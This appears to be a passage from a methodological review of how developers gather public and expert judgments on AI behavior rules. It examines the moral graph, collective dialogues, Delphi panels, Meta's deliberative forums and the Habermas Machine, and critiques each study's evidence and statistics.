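Five hundred people each judging three stories would produce 1,500 judgments. Even if all of these concerned the 100 pairs that became links, each link would rest on about 15 people. Eight people could then decide which value a model should prefer, and a split of eight to seven could easily arise by chance if opinion were evenly divided.

Klingefjord and colleagues are encouraged that the graph contained only one small cycle, in which people judged A wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. But 85 values can form 3,570 pairs, and the graph links only 100 of them, which leaves few opportunities for cycles. GPT-4 also influenced the direction of the links. It was instructed to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding partly to a well-told story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and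 say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people.

A simple check, similar to the tests of wording on moral dilemmas, would be to have GPT-4 write a second story for each pair of values, in which the character moves from one value to the other in the opposite direction, and give it to a random half of the participants. If most readers of each version say that the character became wiser, the link reflects the storytelling.

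When participants chose which values would be wise to apply to their question, they picked cards from the other two questions about as often as cards from their own (38.3% against 38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalize to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are less specific than the researchers intended, since a value specific to advising a frightened girl should be less useful for a question about rioters' weapons.

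About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 75% gained respect for the other participants. These scores were higher than those from two Polis consultations that the researchers ran for comparison. How people felt about their card was unrelated to how ideological their first message had been. But people can feel well represented by the same value and still disagree about what a model should do. Someone who thinks models should stay out of elections might leave the interview with a card about helping voters think for themselves. Someone who wants the model to write campaign speeches, so that voters hear both sides, could feel completely represented by the same card. The developer would still have to decide whether to allow the speeches.

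Of the three consultations, this one did the most in a single visit. Participants learned about other people's values and read a reason for moving from one value to another, which usually takes a second round in a Delphi. They did not see a median or histogram, which might have pulled them toward the majority. However, the reasons came from stories invented by GPT-4, not from other participants. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing these with real stories from participants' own conversations.

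They also came closest to asking people about the result. After the main task, they showed participants where their value had landed in the graph, next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. 89% thought the position was fair. This was a useful check on the procedure, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made one like it, but it doesn't show whether anyone's own judgment had changed. 70% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, but they had finished their own cards before they saw anyone else's. Some might have written a different card at the end of the 15 minutes, and asking them to edit it once more would have taken only a few more minutes.

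## What happens when people revise their judgments about AI over several rounds?

People can reconsider a rule by reading a new version and saying whether it is better, or by rating the same version again after hearing what others think. Most projects that have asked people about AI more than once have done one or the other.

### A policy in five steps

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, revised a text. With a grant from the OpenAI program that also supported the moral graph, they wrote guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each of the three runs took about two weeks, involved 1,500 or 1,600 Americans, and cost roughly $10,000 in recruitment. The steps were as follows:

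1. In a "collective dialogue" on the online platform Remesh, 250 to 300 people read about the issue, answered open questions, and voted on some of one another's answers. Software predicted how they would have voted on the rest.
2. The researchers scored each answer by its support in the least favorable demographic group, so an answer that 80% of Democrats but only 50% of Republicans agreed with could score 50% at most. GPT-4 turned the highest-scoring answers into 30 to 40 clauses, and the researchers kept 7 to 15 of them.
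3. Experts, whom the researchers found through personal contacts, criticized the draft, and the researchers revised it.
4. In a second dialogue, 250 to 300 people read the policy, said what worried them about it, and gave reasons for and against supporting it. The researchers revised it again.
5. About 1,000 people read the final policy with a selection of those reasons, then voted on each clause and on the whole.

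Support for the final policies was 75% for medical advice, 78% for vaccines, and 81% for wars and conflicts. A clause in the wars and conflicts policy, similar to the rule on political persuasion, forbids persuasive arguments that justify or glorify violence, even if a user asks for arguments on both sides of a conflict. That clause had 88% support.

The text went through several rounds, but most participants probably took part in only one, because Konya and colleagues recruited a separate sample for each dialogue. They do not say whether they excluded people who had taken part before. This design has some advantages over a Delphi, since dissenters can't drift toward the median from round to round and nobody has to return for the final vote. But the final vote is a one-shot survey about a much-edited text, so it can't show whether later rounds improved anyone's judgment.

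Bringing the same people back can be hard. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted statements about AI safety for the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, a consultation with OpenAI. Six of them attended the follow-up roundtable.

### Did the revisions help?

Nobody knows whether support rose between the draft and the final text, because the public never voted on the draft. In the fourth step, Konya and colleagues asked people whether they supported each section of the policy, but experts had edited it by then, and the researchers did not publish the answers. The draft might have received just as much support, since they had built it from answers that every demographic group tended to support.

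A revision can also improve a text and make it less popular. The draft on medical advice told the assistant to use "trusted sources" without defining them. Doctors asked for more guidance, so the researchers added a clause ranking sources from medical society guidelines down to individual doctors' opinions. It got 64% support, the second-lowest figure among the policy's 11 clauses. People may find it easier to support "trusted sources" when they can each imagine their own favorites, but a model needs a rule for which source to follow when two conflict. Support is therefore a poor measure of whether an edit improved the text. Support also depends on the setting, since a clause with the same ranking got 73% in the vaccine policy.

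Konya and colleagues could easily have measured how revising the draft affected support by giving the original to a random half of the final 1,000 voters. With 500 people per group, the standard error of the difference would be just under 3 percentage points. Comparing votes from different stages would be less reliable, because opinions also change when the draft doesn't. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many of the teams it funded found that public opinion changed frequently, "even day-to-day".

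In the final dialogue, the researchers asked participants whether they supported the policy, had them evaluate each clause, and then asked again during the same visit. Support rose every time, although the text was the same. Some people may have understood the policy better after going through it clause by clause. Others may have felt that they ought to approve the whole because they had just approved most of its parts. No group answered twice without evaluating the clauses, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

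The choice of participants probably mattered at least as much as the edits. Of the people who voted on the medical policy, 26% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% in a national survey by the Pew Research Center. Support differed sharply by attitude:

| Opinion of AI | Share in Pew's survey | Share of voters on the medical policy | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
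| More excited than concerned | 10% | 31% | 87% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 36% | 43% | 78% |
| More concerned than excited | 52% | 26% | 54% |

Reweighting the votes to match Pew's figures gives:

(10 × 87 + 36 × 78 + 52 × 54) / 98 ≈ 66%

The policy would then fall short of a 70% threshold. Konya and colleagues make a similar correction and conclude that true support could be up to 10 points lower than they measured. They missed this division because they checked for agreement only across demographic groups. Support differed by just 6 points among Democrats, independents and Republicans, but by 33 points between the most and least enthusiastic groups in the table.

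The process also did little for people who rejected its premise. OpenAI reports that every session included a small group who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, and that majority voting produced outcomes this group strongly disagreed with. Editing can address complaints about a clause's wording or scope, but not the objection that the clause shouldn't exist.

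### Agreeing on aims

In the next project, some of the same researchers asked the public about goals instead of rules. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) argues that a vote on a rule mixes what people want with what they predict the rule will do, which it calls "normative-empirical conflation". Suppose two people both want a user in a mental health crisis to get help. One thinks a list of hotlines works best, and the other thinks such a list makes the user close the window. They will vote differently on a rule about hotlines even though they want the same thing.

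The researchers therefore divided the work between the public and experts. For each of three kinds of mental health conversation, about 300 people proposed outcomes the model should seek or avoid and values it should respect. GPT-4 condensed the most widely supported ideas into a list, seven mental health experts improved the wording, and about 300 people voted on the result. The researchers kept only items with at least about 75% support overall and 66% in every group, thresholds they admit are somewhat arbitrary. Experts then worked out rules for achieving these objectives, but the public did not vote on the rules.

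Support for the lists of objectives ranged from 96% to 98%. It was at least 92% in every group, and this time the groups included people with different attitudes to AI. As in 2023, the public voted only on the version that experts had edited, so there is no way to tell what the editing contributed.

Konya and colleagues compare these figures with 76% support for an earlier policy on mental health, and suspect that separating aims from predictions explains the difference. But none of the three policies from 2023 had 76% support overall. The figure appears to come from one clause of the medical policy, on how to respond to users in crisis. A list of goals is also easier to support than a rule. Hardly anyone would oppose the objective that "the user avoids impulsive actions", for example. But one of the rules that experts matched to it bars the model from offering unsolicited advice on personal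 decisions, and some people who support that objective might still want the model to warn a user about a violent partner.

Leaving the rules to experts works well if the remaining disagreements are about facts. If goals conflict, the experts also have to decide which goal matters more. *Chain of Alignment* scores a rule on each objective by subtracting the share of experts who think it will hurt from the share who think it will help, then averages the scores across objectives.

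Suppose that a developer used this method for the political-content clause, and that the public had agreed on two objectives: candidates with little money can reach voters, and nobody manipulates voters. All seven experts think the clause will help with the first. Four think it will hurt the second, and three expect no effect. The score is:

(7/7 − 4/7) / 2 ≈ 0.21

This average is positive and within the range of 0.13 to 0.65 that the real mental health rules received. But it gives the two objectives equal weight, and people on both sides of the political-content clause disagree about that weighting. The experts could be right about every consequence and still produce a rule that much of the public would reject. To find out whether people would accept the rule, the developer would have to show them the rule and its expected effects, which OpenAI did not do after its 2025 survey.

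The study offers weak evidence that a structured second look can improve expert judgment. The experts first said whether they supported each rule, then assessed its effect on every objective, and then rated its importance. The importance ratings had a weak positive correlation (0.29 on average) with how useful the rule proved for evaluating the model's responses, while initial support had a weak negative one (−0.17). But the experts answered a different question the second time, and the researchers tested the rules on only 65 responses, so the result is at most a reason to run a proper experiment.

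### Three rounds with 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts the same questions in each round of a three-round Delphi study and let them revise their answers. The study ran between September and November 2025 and covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. The experts estimated how severe the harm would be over the next five years. They also rated from 1 to 5 how vulnerable various actors and industries were, and how responsible each actor was for addressing the risk. Before the second and third rounds, they saw histograms of the group's answers, other experts' anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments.

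The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organizations and governments took no new measures against them. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and mostly assigned responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies, and the developers of general-purpose AI. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

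A developer choosing between one round and several would learn most from how the answers changed, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports whether their spread shrank between rounds. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could calculate this, but the result would be hard to interpret. The study had no group that answered again without feedback. The later questionnaires also came with each expert's previous answers filled in, so an expert who reconsidered a rating and kept it left the same record as one who skipped the question.

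In the final round, 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5 met the consensus rule, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. The rule, which also applied to responsibility, required at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median and a majority to be exactly on it. The methods section defines that majority as more than 60%, but the supplement defines it as more than 50%.

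Some of this contrast comes from the rule. When the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half of the ratings must be 5, so the 50% requirement is almost automatically met. When the median is 3, ratings can fall on either side of it, so fewer than half may be 3. But the 90% requirement is easier to meet when the median is 3, because ratings of 2, 3 and 4 all count, so the experts probably did agree more about the extreme cases.

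### Who is exposed, and who should act?

Saeri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disagreement that remained. Disagreement about who is vulnerable is "largely empirical", because better evidence about who is exposed to a risk could in principle settle it. Disagreement about who is responsible is "largely normative". For example, experts disagreed about whether companies that supply computing power should answer for harms caused by interacting AI agents. More data wouldn't settle this, because the answer depends on how much responsibility a person assigns to distant causes. Saeri and colleagues think the Delphi exposed such disagreements but didn't resolve them.

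This distinction is useful for a behavior specification, but the responsibility ratings don't isolate the normative judgment. The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of whether an actor should address a risk, whether it can, and whether it contributes to the harm. The last two are largely factual, so an expert who gave cloud companies a 2 may have thought they had no duty to act or no means to.

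In their comments on discrimination by AI systems, the experts disagreed about both what can be done and what should be done. One expert could not see how to hold infrastructure companies responsible without giving up on privacy. Another replied, in effect, that these companies control which models and bias checks are available, and that many developers switch on the supplied check and trust it. A survey could test whether developers do this, but it couldn't establish how much privacy is worth giving up to reduce discrimination. Separate ratings for "can" and "should", like Turoff's for feasibility and desirability, would have shown how much the experts disagreed about each.

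Some comments also answered other experts. One expert dismissed a common explanation of bias as hand-waving, and another was surprised that so few colleagues saw a high risk of toxic content in arts and recreation. Because Saeri and colleagues selected these excerpts, we can't tell from them how often anyone changed a rating. But the excerpts are evidence that some experts read opposing reasons and argued back, which they couldn't have done in a one-shot survey with a comment box. Such a survey could still have exposed much of the original disagreement.

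The published data could allow a more revealing test of whether the experts learned facts from one another. If they did, their vulnerability ratings should have converged more than their responsibility ratings. Equal convergence would be more consistent with experts moving toward the group average. RAND's students converged about as much on values as on facts. The test would be imperfect because the responsibility ratings include factual judgments and people can also learn moral arguments from one another.

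An unclear question has to be reworded, because repeated ratings can't fix it. When the experts rated risks to the welfare of AI systems, their comments revealed that some were thinking of harm to the systems and others of harm to humans. The researchers left these ratings out of the main figures and warned readers not to conclude from the low scores that the risk was unimportant.

### A second round with new questions

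*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy Delphi, held in mid-2024, that asked European policymakers, academics and other specialists about the governance of AI. The second questionnaire mentioned general findings from the first but asked different questions, about more concrete policies, and nobody had to revise an earlier answer.

Between rounds, the panel also lost ten of its 22 respondents and gained seven new ones, leaving 19. Ojanen and colleagues saw no systematic differences between the 12 returning respondents and the seven new ones, but with groups this small, they could easily have missed a difference of half a point on a five-point scale.

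The first round was useful partly because it revealed problems with the questionnaire. Respondents said that the ranking questions were hard to answer and that many options seemed equally important, so the second round used only rating scales and open questions. In one of the first-round rankings, respondents had placed citizen participation last among the priorities for AI governance, even though several stressed its importance in their comments. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that people may value participation but choose more technical measures when they have to prioritize, perhaps because those seem more feasible.

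Asking about desirability and probability separately also revealed a gap that a single rating would have hidden. 86% of respondents considered strong global institutions for governing AI desirable, but only 28% thought they were likely by the end of the decade. This gap appeared in people's first answers, so finding it did not require asking them to revise.

Although consensus wasn't the aim, the researchers labeled their results by level of consensus, and the labels can mislead. When they asked whether governments would severely restrict large AI models for safety reasons in the next few years, 41% chose "unlikely" and 41% chose the neutral midpoint. The researchers added the two together and reported a high consensus. Panelists who saw only that label might think the question was settled, even though half of the people counted as agreeing had taken no side.

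### Revising a text and revising a judgment

Revising a text in response to a group's criticisms can make it fit the group better even if nobody's values or opinions change. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a British study of public policy questions that used the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. The system drafted statements from the opinions of four or five people, then revised them using the group's criticisms and the same original opinions.

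This can help a developer, because a model has to follow the specification's text. Splitting the political-content clause into separate parts for speeches and anonymous attacks, for example, would make it clearer even to people who still oppose it. But if support then rises, the developer can't cite the increase as evidence that panelists thought more carefully about political persuasion.

Judgments can also improve while the text stays the same. A supporter who learns how campaigns use manipulative leaflets may keep her rating of 8 but come to understand what the other side fears. The histogram of ratings wouldn't change, so a developer who looked only at the ratings would conclude that the round had achieved nothing.

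As of late 2026, no published randomized study appears to have compared one round with several for writing rules on AI behavior. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), one of two recent studies that come close, used simulated people. In 1,000 deliberations, these personas drafted rules for large groups of AI agents. They rated their own group's rules 4.65 on average, compared with 3.97 for another group's. In 90% of cases, a persona found the rule it most wanted in its own group's text, compared with 69% for another group's. These results suggest that the rules reflected what the personas who wrote them wanted, but they don't show whether more rounds would have improved the rules or the judgments.

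*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment with real people on US policy questions, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. Before a group discussion, the researchers randomly assigned participants to reflect alone, reflect with an AI, or watch an irrelevant video. The video group served as a control, which the collective dialogues and the expert Delphi lacked. However, the experiment tests the effect of preparing for a discussion, not the effect of the number of rounds.

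A developer could measure both kinds of revision in one experiment. Suppose that 1,000 people rate a clause once. The developer then randomly divides them into four groups of 250 and asks them to vote on either the original draft or the revised text, with or without first reading other participants' reasons. The results might look like this:

| | Support for the draft | Support for the revised text |
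|---|---|---|
| Without others' reasons | 65% | 75% |
| After reading others' reasons | 70% | 80% |

In this invented example, revising the text adds 10 points and reading the reasons adds 5. A developer who compared only the first cell with the last would see a rise of 15 points and might credit all of it to deliberation. The standard error of each comparison is again just under 3 points, so the effect of revising the text is clear, but the effect of reading the reasons could still be chance. If many people did not return for the second vote, the developer would also need to check that similar people had dropped out of all four groups.

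Even a clear 5-point rise wouldn't prove that the reasons had improved anyone's judgment, because a misleading argument can win votes too. The developer could also ask everyone to explain the main argument against their own vote, and have the explanations scored by graders who don't know which group each person was in. If the people who had read the reasons scored higher, they would have learned something about the dispute, even if their votes hadn't changed.

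## Does discussion change judgments differently from written feedback?

If a Delphi panelist reads that small campaigns can't afford speechwriters, she has no way to ask the writer which campaigns he means. In a live discussion, the panelist could ask and get an answer in seconds. RAND gave up this advantage to avoid the pressures of committee meetings. Organizers of deliberative forums keep the conversation and try to make it fair with moderators, balanced briefings and a panel of experts.

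Written feedback has done at least as well as discussion on questions of fact. When Dalkey compared the two in some of his 1968 experiments, face-to-face discussion made the group's estimate worse more often than better, while anonymous feedback did the opposite. In 2011, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong had 227 people answer ten factual questions using meetings, Delphi or one of two other methods. Delphi groups were more accurate than meetings on two questions and about as accurate on the other eight, though people preferred talking in person. These results may not carry over to values, since a conversation could help someone understand her opponents without making her better at estimating percentages.

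### A weekend on chatbots

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several forums on AI with Meta. The forums use Deliberative Polling, in which a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, learns about the issues, discusses them, and answers again. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on the October 2023 forum, where participants considered how chatbots should behave.

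The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 members of its online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About 5,500 were interested in taking part. YouGov invited 3,974 of them and assigned the rest to a control group. Of those invited, 1,545 (39%) attended. They received briefing materials, checked by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against 38 proposals. They discussed the proposals by video in small groups, where software managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet members and intervened when someone was rude. Each group also prepared questions for experts who disagreed with one another.

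The 1,108 people who completed the control group's part answered both questionnaires but received no briefing and discussed nothing. They are the retest group that most Delphi studies lack. One proposal would let a chatbot use people's past conversations to improve their experience without telling them. Its average rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, changed as follows:

| Country | Participants | Control group | Difference |
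|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

In the US, more than a third of the fall also occurred in the control group, which had not attended the forum. In Germany about half did, and the remaining difference between the groups was not statistically significant. On another proposal, to make chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user, German participants lowered their rating by 0.69 points, a highly significant change. But the German control group lowered theirs by 0.50 points, which leaves only 0.19 points that the forum could explain.

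Still, the forum changed some opinions. Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each country, for a total of 144 comparisons. Thirty of the differences were significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. Most of the 30 were between 0.4 and 1.2 points.

The count of 30 is probably a little generous. The researchers used t-tests, which normally treat each person's answer as independent, but people who have spent a weekend talking to each other may move together. If groups have m members whose answers have a correlation of ρ within each group, the sample is worth only this many independent people:

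number of participants / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If 400 participants deliberate in groups of ten and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much statistical information as 210 independent participants. The same loss occurs in any panel whose members influence one another, including a Delphi panel.

The two groups also differed in who stayed in the study. The participants were the 39% of invited people who attended a weekend of discussion, while the controls were the 74% who filled in a second questionnaire. People who volunteer for such a weekend may be unusually willing to change their minds. The standard remedy would be to compare everyone invited with everyone in the control group, but only the invited people who attended got the second questionnaire.

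In Germany, participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum. This makes the largest German effect hard to interpret. Participants' rating of a proposal that chatbots should rely mainly on the user's national organizations for information rose from 5.32 to 5.80, while the control group's rating fell from 6.02 to 5.49. These changes differ by 1.01 points, but the final ratings are only 0.31 points apart. If the initial gap was partly chance, some of the 1.01 points is regression to the mean.

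The views of people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't generally grew closer, but other gaps between participants widened. Brazilian men's support for humanlike chatbots rose from 60% to 63%, while Brazilian women's fell from 53% to 49%, though a change of this size could be chance in a sample of 336. Germans under 25 moved away from older Germans on whether chatbots may be offensive. If people had only averaged their opinions within mixed groups, these gaps should have shrunk.

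They also became better informed. The share of Americans who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose from 34% to 50%, and among Germans it rose from 40% to 60%. But the briefing materials contained the answers to all the knowledge questions, so people could have learned them without talking to anyone. The opinion changes are also hard to attribute to discussion, because the control group got neither the briefing nor the discussion. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the whole weekend, and a one-shot survey with the same briefing might have produced much of it.

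### Agents and glasses

The October 2024 forum covered AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, it involved around 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with a control group of around 1,000. Participants wanted agents to ask clarifying questions and were less comfortable with agents completing tasks in ways they couldn't see. They accepted agents that remember past behavior but preferred to choose for themselves whether agents do so.

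Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in a forum on AI agents in November 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from the US and India, favored agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They were more open to risky uses if the user had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they wanted agents to ask users about their culture instead of inferring it from location or language. Both summaries report participants' final views but not how much those views had changed.

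Conditions such as "only if I approve the last step" are useful for a behavior specification, but a rating from 1 to 9 would not record them. A panelist who objects to an agent making payments might accept an agent that asks first. But a survey could include that option too, once someone had thought of it.

The most recent detailed results concern AI glasses, which can record what their wearer sees. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports on a Meta forum of 319 Americans, also held in November 2025. Support for glasses that record only when the wearer tells them to rose from 73% to 86%. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 63% to 80%, and support for no rules in public fell from 36% to 24%.

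Opposition to glasses that decide for themselves when to record rose by 18 percentage points, from 55% to 73%. That sounds like a large change of heart, but the number of supporters barely fell:

| Answer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 54.7% | 72.7% | +18.0 |
| In the middle | 13.8% | 7.4% | −6.4 |
| Support | 18.2% | 16.0% | −2.2 |
| Don't know or no answer | 13.3% | 3.9% | −9.4 |

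The net movement came mostly from people without a clear view. Similarly, in the experiment by Girard and colleagues, the students who learned from feedback were mainly those who had first said they weren't sure. These are net figures for the forum, though, so more supporters may have switched sides while others moved the opposite way. The forum had a control group, but the report compares it with the participants only before the event, so we can't say how much of the 18 points the discussion caused.

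When participants in an AI company's forum come out liking AI more, outsiders have reason to check whether the briefing was balanced. In all ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, more people said after deliberating that AI had a positive impact on their lives, with increases ranging from 1 point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. People may have learned that the technology was more useful than they had thought, and some had tried it in the meantime. In 2023, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60% to 71%. In the glasses forum, 20% of participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions, though over 90% said it gave everyone a chance to take part.

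None of these results show whether people still held their new views months later. In *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, the Stanford lab announced calls with participants from every past forum to explain the findings and Meta's response. At almost no extra cost, the lab could use a short private questionnaire before each call to ask participants whether they still hold those views.

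### When talking makes people more extreme

Averaging leaves a group's mean unchanged, but discussion can make it more extreme. Since the 1960s, psychologists have found that groups whose members lean the same way often lean further that way after talking, an effect called group polarization. If the panel of ten met to discuss the political-content clause, its mean rating might rise from 7.1 to 8. One explanation is that eight supporters and two opponents will mostly produce arguments in favor, so each supporter hears new reasons for her existing view. Another is that people want to appear at least as committed as the rest of the group.

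In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together small groups from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterward, the liberals were generally more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Members of each group also agreed with one another more than before, so a developer who ran only the Boulder groups might have mistaken that agreement for a well-founded consensus.

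These groups were like-minded by design and lacked the balanced briefings, moderators and experts of a Deliberative Poll. In 2022, Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn published an analysis of 21 Deliberative Polls to test whether the same thing happens in moderated forums. Across 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue, they checked whether members' opinions became more alike, whether group averages moved toward the nearer extreme, and whether groups moved toward the initial views of their socially advantaged members. None of these effects was strong or routine. Opinions became slightly more alike, and the averages, if anything, became slightly more moderate.

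Fishkin directs the Stanford lab, so he isn't a neutral judge of its method, but the sample is large and the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that discussion inevitably polarizes people. Some groups could still have polarized, because groups that became more moderate would offset them in the average. The result also doesn't show which safeguard matters most, because mixed membership, briefings, experts and moderation were all used together.

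Written feedback can also polarize panelists. If an organizer circulates all ten panelists' comments, the supporters still read mostly arguments in favor. But an organizer can give each side equal space more easily in writing than in conversation, and dissenters can object anonymously without having to interrupt anyone.

### Moral dilemmas in groups of three

Joaquin Navajas and colleagues studied what helps people agree on moral questions without a moderator. In experiments published in 2019, they asked live audiences in two countries (3,288 people in one study and 582 in another) to rate how acceptable a controversial action was in several moral scenarios. People then formed groups of three and tried to agree on a rating.

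Groups that succeeded often had members with extreme views but little confidence in them, and a confident member with a moderate view. The researchers called these confident moderates "confident grays" and found that they had the most weight in the group's judgment. They seemed to act as mediators.

Suppose three panelists rate the political-content clause 1, 4 and 9. The plain average is 4.7, but if the panelist at 4 is sure of her view and the others aren't, discussion is likely to bring the group closer to 4. That can be good if her confidence comes from having considered both sides. But she may just be a confident person, and confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in RAND's 1968 experiments. A Delphi summary removes this influence, because a 4 on a histogram looks the same whoever gave it. It also leaves out whatever she knows that justifies her confidence, unless she writes it down.

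The groups had no experts or briefing to rely on, so their agreements must have come from the conversation. But people learned each other's ratings and reasons while doing a task that rewarded compromise. The results can't show which of these led someone to change their rating, or whether a group's rating was wiser than the three ratings it replaced.

### The Habermas Machine

A computer can also stand between people who disagree. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine for this purpose and named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The original experiments, published by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues in *Science* in 2024, involved 5,734 people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure and defend it. It takes about 15 minutes per question:

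1. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, based on what she wrote.
3. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election. The members rank the leading statements themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
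4. The members criticize the winner in writing. The system uses their criticisms and original opinions to draft new statements, and the members rank those.
5. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators just over 56% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. The machine took seconds to do a task that took people several minutes. Tessler and colleagues tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

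Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first ones, even after the researchers accounted for the extra time and effort people had put in. This is some of the best evidence that another round can produce a text that the people who asked for the changes consider better, though it doesn't show that their judgments improved.

Groups were less divided afterward, so some people did change their minds. They may have given in to the majority, although the statements themselves did not favor it. In the first round, majority and minority opinions influenced the text roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the criticisms, the minority had more influence than its share of the group. In a group of five split four to one, the dissenter would have a fifth of the influence on a proportional statement and would tend to have more on the revised one. Even with a statement that included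 her argument, she could still abandon her position because four people disagreed with her.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with a sample that matched the British population, groups shifted toward the same position on certain topics. If people had only followed the majority in their own group, groups with opposite majorities should have moved apart. The shared shift may have happened because certain arguments persuaded people wherever they came up, or because the same model wrote statements for every group and those statements favored the same position each time.

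The experiment comes closer than the forums to isolating the effect of reasons. As *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes, the machine does not inform participants, and they never talk to one another. They see other people's views only in a text that a model has written to win their approval. To test whether the arguments or the skillful wording changed their minds, a developer could show some groups the machine's statement and others a plain list of the same arguments.

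### Is common ground the right target?

Later critics object to the goal as well as the method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation. On Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think that discussion should be steered toward consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to optimize, what data to train on and how to combine preferences already involves taking a view of what deliberation is for. She and Oleart also argue that technical fixes of this kind take politics out of public life.

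Tessler and colleagues reply to worries about fairness by noting that the machine's voting rule is explicit, so designers can inspect it and change it, for instance to give minorities more weight. In a predecessor of the system, researchers had tried rules ranging from counting everyone equally to considering only the person who disagreed most. Tessler and colleagues also say that designers need to build in fairness and keep checking for it.

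This is a good partial answer to Palomo Hernández, because a visible choice is easier to challenge than a hidden one, though someone still has to make it. It doesn't answer Volpe's objection, since every version of the rule is designed to find a statement that people will accept. On the political-content clause, all ten panelists might endorse "models should support healthy political debate", which wouldn't settle whether a model should write the speech. A policy Delphi would report the disagreement instead.

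*Habermolt* (2026) notes that a machine can summarize thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion evolves. Asking in rounds requires about the same attention from participants whether an organizer or a model writes the summary.

### Information or conversation?

Two older studies come closer to separating the effect of information from the effect of discussion. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found that jurors in the Bloomfield Track case changed their minds mostly while visiting the road and hearing from witnesses, and less during the formal discussions that followed. Since the information always came first, there may have been less left for the discussions to change. Jurors may also have thought harder about the evidence because they knew they would soon have to discuss it.

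A Deliberative Poll in New Haven, Connecticut, avoided the problem of order by varying which topic participants discussed first. Half discussed an airport expansion and then the sharing of tax revenue between towns, and the other half did the reverse. At the midpoint, each group could serve as a control for the topic it had not yet discussed. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues, who published the results in 2010, found that the sessions had a slight effect on opinions about the airport, which was already a heated local issue, and a much larger effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about.

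Most people have given the political-content clause about as little thought as revenue sharing, so discussion might change their ratings considerably. Other research on Deliberative Polls found that preferences became closer to single-peaked after deliberation, especially on less familiar issues. A median rating can't provide this gain in meta-consensus. But Deliberative Poll sessions include expert answers as well as conversation, so even the New Haven design can't separate the effects of the two.

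A developer could test whether live discussion is worth the expense by giving the whole panel the same briefing, then having half discuss the clause in small groups and the other half read transcripts of those discussions. Both halves would receive the same facts and arguments, but only the first could ask questions and feel pressure from the group. If the readers understood the opposing side just as well and gave similar ratings, the developer would not need to bring the panel together for a weekend.
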